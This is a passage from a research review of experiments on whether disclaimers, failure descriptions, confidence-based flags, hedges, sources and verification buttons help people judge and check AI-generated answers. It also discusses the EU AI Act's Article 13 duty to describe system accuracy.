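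Changing the wording of a notice has had weak and inconsistent effects on how credible people find a text. Henestrosa's *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025) reports three experiments run with Joachim Kimmerle and also published as *Always Check Important Information!* Before reading an article on a scientific topic, people read a "disclaimer", which was a short introduction to AI text generation. Some disclaimers only described the technology, while others added its strengths, its limitations or both.

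In the first experiment, 341 German speakers read two passages on climate change. Whether the introduction stressed AI's strengths or limitations made almost no difference to how credible they found the passages, but neutral wording scored almost a full point higher than emotional wording on a seven-point scale. In the second, 409 Americans read an article about fat-shaming. Learning about AI's limitations made them rate an AI author as less credible, unless a human had checked and revised the text. In the third, 512 German speakers read about social media and mental health, and those who had learned about AI's limitations rated the author as slightly more credible. Henestrosa suggests that explaining a technology may itself inspire confidence, even when the explanation describes weaknesses.

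None of these experiments compared an accurate article with an inaccurate one, so a drop in credibility wouldn't have been an improvement. They are more useful as evidence about attention. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 284 of their 657 recruits because they wrongly described the introduction they had just read. Some of them may have read it carefully and misjudged it, because many took even the basic description of AI as praise. But in the third experiment, 154 people failed a test of what the introduction had mentioned. The results above come from people who passed such tests, and even these people rated the articles much the same whichever introduction they had read.

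### Placement and timing

The notices that helped all appeared with the AI's answers, whereas most of those that did nothing appeared only once.

| Experiment | Where the notice appeared | Did it improve judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | On every answer | Yes, slightly |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | At the end of each piece of advice | Probably |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | At the end of each piece of advice | Not clearly |
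| Bo's classroom trial | Within the tutor's replies | Less reliance on wrong guidance |
| Kıyak and colleagues | With each piece of advice | The cases had no right answer |
| Peters and Scharlau | Once, before the task | No |
| Spearing and colleagues, short notice | Once, after the article | No |
| Henestrosa | Once, before the article | The articles contained no planted errors |

Peters and Scharlau noticed the same pattern and suggest that a notice displayed throughout might work better than an instruction given beforehand. This is plausible, since someone judging the two-hundredth image may have forgotten what they heard before the first. But none of these experiments tested the same notice in different positions, and they differed in many other ways. Placement also can't explain why Bo and colleagues' disclaimer seemed to help with the LSAT questions but not clearly with the jars, because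 it was in the same position for both.

The timing of a warning seems to matter less than its content. The skepticism instruction came before the AI's advice, and the short notice in the economics experiment came after the article, but neither helped. The correction in the second economics experiment also came after the article, and it did help, probably more because it identified that particular article as misleading than because of when it appeared.

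Even if some notices worked because they appeared beside each answer, the benefit may not last. Most of these experiments took participants eight to 16 minutes, too short for them to become habituated to the notices as people do to security alerts. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect disclaimers to work best for new users or in short interactions, such as a student's occasional session with a tutoring chatbot. Disclaimers may therefore work less well for people who use ChatGPT every day.

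### The choice of outcome

A notice can appear to work or fail depending on which outcome researchers measure. If Spearing and colleagues had measured only trust in AI, their passage about AI's flaws would have seemed effective.

An experiment can also miss a benefit because of what it measures. The medical students had no errors to catch, and Henestrosa's readers had no inaccurate article to compare with an accurate one, so neither set of experiments is evidence that notices fail to help people find errors. The clearest negative results are from the image-sorting and economics experiments, but the economics experiments measured agreement with a theory, and people may agree with it for reasons unrelated to the article.

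*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (2026) was a randomized trial with Chinese adults aged 60 and over, recruited through community sites, clinic waiting areas and the messaging app WeChat. Half saw screenshots of an ordinary chatbot. The other half saw screenshots with a bundle of safety cues: generic source labels, a statement of uncertainty and a prompt to verify. One scenario was a decision about travel or services, and the other was about sleep and fatigue.

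The main outcome was how strongly participants intended to verify what they had read. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust, intended reliance and a behavioral proxy for verification. The verification measures come closer than a credibility rating to showing whether doubt changes what people decide to do. But the cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show which of them matters. Participants were also looking at a screenshot, with no task of their own that depended on the answer.

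Intentions also "do not perfectly predict behavior", as *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, an experiment with college students, points out. The parent would probably say in a survey that they intended to check important information. Even the effect on intentions is uncertain for medical disclaimers, which had mixed effects on stated willingness to seek a second opinion in *But it sounded confident*, a survey of 115 people by Denecke and Gabarron (2026).

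### Whether the reader could spot the error

Another possibility is that a general notice helps only when people can spot the error by looking for it. Neon green is an implausible color, and an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it. But many of the beans in the jars were hidden, so nobody could count them. Readers of the economics article would have needed to know that a professor and a conference didn't exist.

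Nahar and colleagues offer part of this explanation. They write that greater motivation can improve detection only if people have enough ability or prior knowledge, and that their participants may have been more capable than the general public.

Some of the evidence is harder to explain. People who saw the disclaimer on the LSAT questions took only about as long as people who didn't, though they should have taken longer if it had led them to reread the argument carefully. In the shapes task, people who had learned the rules could check the AI's advice by looking at the shape, yet the instruction to be skeptical seemed to help only in the laboratory. With so few experiments, several explanations could fit equally well.

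A direct test would show participants the same notice with two kinds of error, one visible on the page and one that only a search would reveal. Participants would be free to search, and the researchers would record whether they did. If the notice works mainly by prompting a second look, it should help participants catch the first kind of error but do little for the second, which is the kind the parent faced.

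## Experiments that tell users where an AI system fails

A company that has tested its AI system can tell users which types of cases the system handles badly and how often it fails on them, not just that it makes mistakes. Most experiments on giving users this information have used classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories, because their errors are easy to count and group.

### Hotel reviews, satellite photographs and birds

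The term *behavior description* comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which reports the main experiment of this kind. The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave each person one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, labeling satellite photographs, or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw those answers along with descriptions of where the AI failed.

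The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its errors, and told participants that it was 90% accurate. Each participant labeled 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group (40%) and one of five in another (20%), so its overall accuracy was 73%. Participants who received descriptions saw a note on each of the ten cases in the weak groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

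The table shows the weak groups and the results for overall accuracy. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 20% of the time | Descriptions compared with no AI | Descriptions compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Under 50 words | More than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points better | No significant difference |
| Satellite photographs | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
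| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | 0 to 16 points better | No significant difference |

People who had both the AI's advice and the descriptions did better than unaided people in two of the three tasks, but some or all of that gain may have come from the advice. They did not do significantly better in any task than people who had the same advice without the descriptions. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed an improvement of several percentage points, so it doesn't show that the descriptions were useless.

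Cabrera and colleagues expected the gain to come from cases where the AI was weak, because people could now correct it. They found such an improvement in only one of the six weak groups, the two woodpeckers. That result is probably not due to chance, even with six groups tested (p = 0.002). But an improvement in one group is much less than Blanchard and colleagues suggest in their review, where they write that the descriptions improved "error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains". The experiment also didn't measure verification, since the labels people chose don't show whether they had checked anything.

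Part of the gain came from the ordinary cases, which had no descriptions. In the review task, compared with unaided people, those who saw only the AI's answers scored about 13 points higher on these cases, and those who also had descriptions scored about 20 points higher. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that describing the AI's weak spots led people to rely on it more elsewhere. This is plausible, but they report no significant difference between the two groups with AI help on the ordinary cases in any task.

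The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how willing they were to use it again. A company may therefore be able to admit specific failures without lowering users' opinion of its product. People also took time to make use of the descriptions. In the review task, both AI groups started about equally accurate, and the group with descriptions then improved by about 0.6 points per case. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but it suggests that reading a description once may help less than working with it for a while.

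### Recognizing the case and knowing the answer

The note appeared on exactly the cases it concerned, so participants didn't have to recognize those cases themselves. Most users of a product would lack this advantage. If the researchers had put the same information on a page of instructions, participants would have had to remember that the AI was bad at short reviews and notice when a review was short. Recognizing the relevant cases is fairly easy with reviews and with the references in the parent's summary, but harder with a pair of similar birds.

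A real product might not be able to place the notes so well. In the satellite and bird tasks, the weak groups consisted of images that actually showed, for example, a meadow or a golf course. A system that mislabels meadows can't reliably identify them, so it could only attach a note to its own answer, such as "I often confuse meadows with golf courses." That would work when the AI mixes up the two, but not when it labels a meadow as something else.

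Recognizing a weak case also isn't enough if the user can't work out the right answer. People who judged the reviews without AI were right 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the descriptions didn't improve accuracy in either weak group of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people couldn't tell whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

In that task, however, people could have made better use of the note. A review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on every unmarked review and reversed it on every marked one would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. The people with descriptions averaged below 73%, the score they could have reached by copying the AI every time. Telling them in the note that the opposite answer was usually right might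 have helped them more than the percentage did.

People already had the knowledge they needed for the woodpeckers. Those who worked alone did better on these birds than those who saw only the AI's answers, so the AI's advice had led people into mistakes they would not otherwise have made. Those given the descriptions also did better than those who saw only the answers. The descriptions therefore seem mainly to have undone the harm of bad advice.

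The satellite photographs were easier still. People without the AI labeled about 90% of them correctly, and Cabrera and colleagues think people with the AI spotted its errors without being prompted. This suggests that a description helps most when users would miss an error by themselves but could correct it once alerted. In the checking rule, the description raises p when d is already high.

The parent can look up each reference, so they are in a better position than the people judging reviews. A description for chatbot users therefore has to explain how to check. Such instructions would not have helped participants who had only an image or a text to look at.

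Cabrera and colleagues propose that a good description should be *actionable*, so that users know whether to override the AI and what to do instead; *simple* enough to interpret quickly and remember; and *significant*, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences. Their own notes were simple and significant, but a bare accuracy figure gives people a reason for doubt without showing them what to do about it. "This assistant sometimes invents references, so search for each title" meets all three criteria, although it gives no error rate.

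### Rules about when to trust an AI

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) recorded how people performed with and without a real AI system. An algorithm then searched for clusters of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each cluster. The researchers taught the resulting rules, such as "ignore the AI on images like these", to new participants in a session before the task.

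In one task, people decided whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Some participants learned the rules beforehand, some saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI for each case, and some got both. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
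|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, taught the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, shown recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Teaching the rules raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, the only significant improvement over people who had the AI without rules or recommendations. A similar session with rules from an older algorithm didn't raise accuracy significantly, so Mozannar and colleagues argue that the content of the rules mattered. But people in that session averaged 80.4%, and the difference between the two sessions could easily be due to chance.

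Recommendations on each case did not significantly help in either task. On the exam questions, people who saw them without any teaching were 5 points less accurate than people who had only the AI's answers, though that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. They also took about six seconds longer per question. The woodpecker result therefore doesn't show that a note on the affected case is always best. A recommendation to ignore the AI gives no reason, and people who would get only 53% of the questions right alone often have no better answer.

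Every participant who used the AI, including those who never learned the rules, first saw a card describing its performance. For the traffic-light task, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 75% in daytime or overcast weather, 86% for images with no traffic lights, and 62% for images with one to four. People who had this card but no rules did no better with the AI than without it. No group used the AI without a card, so the experiment can't show whether the card helped. But some of its categories were unusable, because someone trying to decide whether a photograph contains a traffic light can't look up the accuracy for photographs that contain one to four.

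In earlier research, Mozannar and other colleagues asked people to work out and describe an AI's weak spots from examples. Only half described them correctly, and those who did performed significantly better. One reason to write the description for users is that many will not find the pattern themselves.

To write a specific warning for users, someone has to know where the system makes errors. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 participants to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants had help from a classifier that was 80% accurate, and the researchers trained a second model to predict its mistakes. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals, which came from the second model.

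People were more accurate when given any of this information about the AI's performance. Confidence scores and the figures for similar individuals also helped people judge when to follow the AI, and the figures for similar individuals helped slightly more. Even the overall accuracy figure is more informative than the warning "AI can make mistakes", because it gives a rate.

At best, the second model correctly predicted whether the classifier was right 66% of the time. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the classifier's errors came with an above-average accuracy figure, as some errors would in practice. In those cases, a user who trusted the figure would have had more reason to accept the wrong prediction than a user who saw no figure.

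### Few tests with language models

Researchers have run very few experiments in which they told users of a language model where it fails and then measured what the users did. One example is the exam-question part of the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which used a model that is now four years old. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the rules had not helped with the exam questions. They considered three possible reasons: the model had no failure patterns worth teaching, the software hadn't found them, or accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

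To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, they use two quantities:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

In the earlier example of 100 chatbot answers, the ten with citations contained four of the five errors, so their coverage is 80%. Their error ratio is about 0.67, or four wrong answers to six right ones. If users are warned about a group with low coverage, they don't hear about most of the errors, and if the group has a low error ratio, they end up checking many right answers. Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. They add that the threshold should depend on the use, because in medicine a group with even one wrong answer in four may deserve a warning.

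Stringham and colleagues found such groups when they sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required. GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, had only one, which covered 11.2%. The researchers excluded one skill with zero accuracy as an outlier, although a skill on which a model always fails would be the easiest to warn about.

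The comparison suggests that descriptions may become less useful as models improve. A user who learned GPT-4o's one weak skill and always avoided it would still face almost nine-tenths of its errors, spread across skills at which it usually succeeded. Two models on one set of problems can't establish a trend, and both are now far behind the best systems. But if a company's model fails rarely and in many different ways, the company would have trouble writing a short list that covers most of the failures.

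The software was also part of the problem, because the algorithm Mozannar and colleagues had used did not recover the known weak groups accurately. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, came close. Some of the rules people learned in the earlier experiment may therefore have described the model's failures poorly.

Stringham and colleagues asked people in a user study to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching the failure patterns improved these predictions, even though it had not improved the accuracy of people working with the model. Someone can know that a model is likely to fail on a chemistry question and still not know any chemistry. After learning the failure pattern, they rightly doubt the model's answer, but their decision stays wrong because they have no way to check it.

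These were exam questions with fixed answers, so they are still some way from checking a written summary and its references.

### Trust in the cases that nobody marked

Telling users why a system fails may lead them to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them spot camouflaged soldiers in slides of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students who had the explanation trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

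An explanation probably makes a baffling failure seem understood and under control. A chatbot company could produce the same effect by telling users that its assistant "predicts likely words and so can invent facts", which explains why errors happen but doesn't identify which answers are risky. In one of Henestrosa's experiments, described earlier, readers who had learned about AI's limitations likewise found an AI author slightly more credible.

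In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, all the participants with an AI were told that it was 90% accurate, but it was wrong on more than a quarter of the cases they saw. The researchers argue that this mismatch should not affect their comparison, because it was the same with and without descriptions. But only the people with descriptions could explain the mismatch by the AI being bad at the marked cases. The others had reason to wonder whether it was unreliable in general, which could account for part of the difference in how much people relied on it for ordinary cases.

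Relying more on the AI in the unmarked cases did no harm in that experiment, because the AI was right on 19 of the 20. The descriptions covered seven of its eight errors (87.5%). Users given a list with the 11.2% coverage that Stringham and colleagues found for GPT-4o could trust the AI just as much on everything else, but with far less justification.

### Objections to detailed lists

Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often can't repair a failure they know about. A neural network has no single faulty line to correct, training it to avoid one failure can cause others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to find. They present descriptions of failures as a stopgap while developers work on the problem. This argument is weaker for errors that ordinary software can catch, such as a reference that appears in no catalog.

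Another objection is that people can't absorb a long list. Cabrera and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who saw more of a model's inner workings became worse at detecting its errors, apparently because they had too much information. Stringham and colleagues note that, for their mathematics problems, a GPT-3.5 user would have had to learn five failure patterns and a GPT-4o user only one. The usual remedy is to list only the most important failures, or to show each description only when it applies, so that nobody has to memorize it.

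Each of these replies has a drawback. A shorter list covers fewer errors, and people may respond less to notes that appear constantly, as they do to security alerts. A third of the cases in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues carried a note, but each person saw only ten notes in about 15 minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot all day might see hundreds in a month.

The objection about false reassurance is more serious. A partial list may lead people to overlook whatever it omits, as the shortened fault trees did, and adding "and other errors" is unlikely to prevent this. It would be better for the company to say what it has and hasn't tested. Few marketing departments would welcome a statement like "We have not measured how often calculations are wrong", but it would at least stop users from assuming that calculations are reliable because the list doesn't mention them.

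Lists also go out of date. GPT-3.5's list had five weak skills, but GPT-4o had only one by the threshold Stringham and colleagues used, so at least four of the five no longer belonged there. A user who kept following the old list would have avoided GPT-4o on problems it usually solved. It is more dangerous to trust a new model where it fails but the old one was reliable, because people who learned to trust the old model there have no reason to check again.

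Cabrera and colleagues answer that developers can repeat their tests on each new model and publish the new descriptions with it. Users would then learn about changes immediately instead of through mistakes. This seems right, and automated methods would reduce the work of retesting, but it is hard to form a habit around a description that changes every few months. Descriptions that change this often therefore work better as notes on the affected answers than as rules people have to learn. Advice about how to check answers also stays useful longer than advice about how often to expect errors, because searching for a title will still expose an invented reference after the error rate has halved.

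### Who receives such information now

AI companies already publish a good deal about where their models fail, mostly in *system cards*. These reports accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it, what it does well and badly, and what risks the company found. Some are more than a hundred pages long. They are useful to researchers, journalists and business customers deciding whether to use a model, but few people using AI to write a letter to a school board will open one.

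A system card also differs from the descriptions in these experiments. It typically reports scores on standard tests, and readers have to work out which test, if any, resembles their own task. The traffic-light detector's card was much shorter and covered the exact task people were about to do, yet they did no better with the AI than without it until they had learned the rules.

European law will require more specific information for some systems, though for a different audience. *Article 13* of the EU's AI Act covers systems the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply these systems must give instructions to the *deployers*, the organizations that use them. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, by what measure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also report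 how well it performs for particular groups of people.

This amounts to a legal duty to write behavior descriptions, and it raises the same difficulties. The instructions must be "concise" and "complete", requirements that conflict when a system has many weaknesses. The article also requires suppliers to describe changes to the system and its performance, but only changes they had already planned when the system was first assessed. An employer that receives the instructions still has to pass the relevant part to the recruiter who sees the system's output on an applicant.

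The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the act that year and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

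Even then, the parent will not benefit, because a general chatbot that helps someone write a letter isn't a high-risk system under the act and the parent isn't a deployer. The people who buy an AI system for an organization will have the most detailed account of where it fails, while the person reading its answer will often have only the general warning at the bottom of the window.

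## Cues attached to a particular answer

A company can also attach a warning to the answer itself, such as "This answer probably contains a reference that does not exist." With a behavior description, users have to remember where the system fails and recognize those cases themselves. With a warning on the answer, software identifies the cases for them. Users then depend on how well that software detects the chatbot's errors, because any error it misses will have no warning.

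### What a flag tells the user, and what its absence tells them

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and its maker adds a flag that appears on 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers are right, because the chatbot gives so many more right answers than wrong ones. The flag is still worth acting on. With the figures from the earlier example, checking a flagged answer saves an average of 13 minutes, and checking an unflagged one saves less than a minute. Over 100 answers, a user who checks only the flagged ones loses 197 minutes to checks and errors, compared with 300 for checking nothing and 158 for checking only the answers with citations. Following the flag works a little less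 well than knowing in advance which kinds of answers to check, but it requires no such knowledge, and it may catch errors that fit no pattern a person could learn.

The unflagged answers contain 15 of the 50 errors. If a missed error wastes an hour, it is sensible to leave these answers unchecked. Checking one becomes worthwhile only when a missed error would waste more than about six hours.

The same flag also becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the flag still marked the same shares of wrong and right answers, about 7% of flagged answers would be wrong. Checking one would save about three minutes on average, less than the check takes, so users would be right to ignore the flag.

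### How much a model's confidence reveals

A flag could be based on the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally don't see these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared them with readers' judgments of the answers. The study used GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now far behind the best models. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the models' usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

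The researchers then measured how often a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while the readers' ratings scored about 60%. The models' probabilities contained information about errors that was missing from their explanations.

That information is useful but limited. If the confidence scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a flag built from them that marked 10% of right answers would catch only about 40% of wrong ones, not the 70% in the example. About 17% of flagged answers would then be wrong, which would still justify a five-minute check. These estimates are rough, partly because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to include more uncertain answers than the models would normally give.

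In the second experiment, 179 people read answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", with explanations of different lengths. The opening words strongly affected people's confidence that the answer was right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People in this experiment saw every style of wording regardless of how confident the model was, although UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university, described the wording as linked to the model's confidence. The researchers matched the two afterward by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the confidence. In those ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently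 matched its confidence.

Judging the model's answers better did not make people's own answers more accurate, even in the matched ratings. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Like the people in the previous section who learned a model's weak subjects, they could tell which answers to doubt but could not supply better ones.

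### "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge might do more for people who can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, personal for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

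| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Reported doing their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| AI, personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

Personal hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which were not statistically significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, which weakens the evidence that the word "I" matters. They did differ in their willingness to use the system again, which personal hedges lowered and impersonal ones did not. A company might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, even though they seem to work less well.

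The impersonal hedge may have worked more like a flag on particular answers. People in that group agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones, a significant difference. In the group with personal hedges, the figures were 73% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. When an answer was wrong but carried no hedge, people in the personal-hedge group were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of all of them, as a general warning would. These comparisons are partly exploratory, so the difference between the two wordings needs a direct test.

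The researchers placed both kinds of hedge at random on right and wrong answers, so neither carried any information about which answers were wrong. Hedges could still help because the AI was wrong half the time, which made doubting it generally worthwhile. Within the group with personal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about eight points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by three when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy on the hedged answers by about two points. Bo and colleagues' highlighting of uncertain words similarly led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad. Even if the hedges appeared where the flag in the example did, with 27% of marked answers wrong, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. A hedge therefore has to get people to check an answer, not just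 doubt it.

Personal hedges led people to search somewhat more. People who saw them reported searching the web on 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But the hedges restored only a small part of the searching that the AI's answers had replaced. Almost everyone without AI searched, and they finished sooner and were at least as accurate as any group that had it. When the AI was wrong, people without it were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw the wrong answer with a personal hedge.

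### Sources and explanations

Unlike a linked page, an explanation is written by the same model as the answer. If the answer is wrong, the explanation will usually argue for it, so reading it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of error without making an error any less likely. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links. In the study, 308 people were given eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system answered each one and was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

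| What the answer came with | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. People followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when they had sources.

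Explanations also seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. When the AI gave only a wrong answer, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it added an explanation. One participant wrote that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Adding an explanation made the answers more complete, but the researchers had produced the misleading explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

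An explanation can help if it exposes the error, as the highlighted routes did in the maze studies. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers they supported. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People still followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Software that highlighted the two conflicting figures would give a passage-level warning that the reader could confirm without leaving the page.

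Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had links. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links and didn't open them. Those who opened links may have done better because they were more careful people. They still answered incorrectly most of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

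Setting and supervision probably affect these figures. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases where they had any. In the online experiment, people opened links about a quarter of the time. Someone finishing a letter alone at home is more like the online participants.

Links also affect people who don't open them. Participants were more confident in their answers when the AI supplied sources, even if the AI was wrong, and some treated missing links as a warning sign. The parent's reference list can give the same impression of support. If each reference had a link, the parent could discover in seconds that the seventh paper doesn't exist, but only by trying that link. If they tried none, the links could make the summary look better supported than it was.

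### Warnings that describe the error

A flag can also state what is wrong with the answer. A preliminary study by Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, gave 18 people a quiz of 18 multiple-choice questions on American history, with AI answers to help them. A third of the answers were accurate, a third contained subtle errors or biased wording, and a third contained errors that were meant to be obvious. One group saw no warning, another saw ChatGPT's standard notice, and the third saw a warning tailored to the problem in each answer.

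| Warning | Accurate answers | Subtle errors | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored | 100% | 89% | 81% |

The table shows how often people answered the quiz questions correctly. People given the tailored warning did best, but the groups were tiny. If each had six people, the tailored group beat the standard group on obvious errors by 29 correct answers to 25, and one careful participant could account for that. The researchers found a significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.006), but that test includes the group with no warning, so it doesn't show that the tailored warning beat the standard one. People also did worse on the "obvious" errors than on the subtle ones, so the two types may not have differed as intended.

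Some participants found the warnings unhelpful. "The warning messages confuse me. I just want the correct answer", one said. Another wondered why a system that could warn them couldn't give the right answer instead. The study's abstract mentions diminished trust, but the group with tailored warnings reported 0.67 points more trust than the others on a five-point scale.

The second participant's objection is a good one when the software has found the mistake and has the correction, but it often has less information than that. A catalog search can show that reference 7 doesn't exist without showing which real paper, if any, supports the sentence that cites it. Flags may also be too unreliable to justify deleting answers automatically. If the maker of the chatbot in the example deleted every flagged answer, it would remove 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A flag that is usually a false alarm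 can still justify a check, and it would be less confusing if it included what to check.

### Who uses the tools for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested what people do when they can check an answer with little more than a click. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 people each asked what they believed was a new AI health assistant one question from a list, and got a false answer. Some answers were absurd, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

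Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that led to a verification site, and using it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. A final group had neither. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to verify did so. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button.

People who chose to click may already have been more skeptical. The compulsory button guards against this because everyone who had it needed to click before continuing, but McVerry does not report that group's results separately. Every answer was also false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether the site would also have reassured people about true answers.

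Effort is unlikely to have deterred the people who skipped the optional check, since c in the checking rule was close to zero. They either thought an error very unlikely or had little to lose from one. The second explanation is plausible because they had picked their question from someone else's list. The parent has more at stake and might click more readily.

Another experiment suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. The chatbot was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis and friendly phrases. Participants could use any other source, and a web search button sat below the chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, which is better evidence of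 checking than people's own reports.

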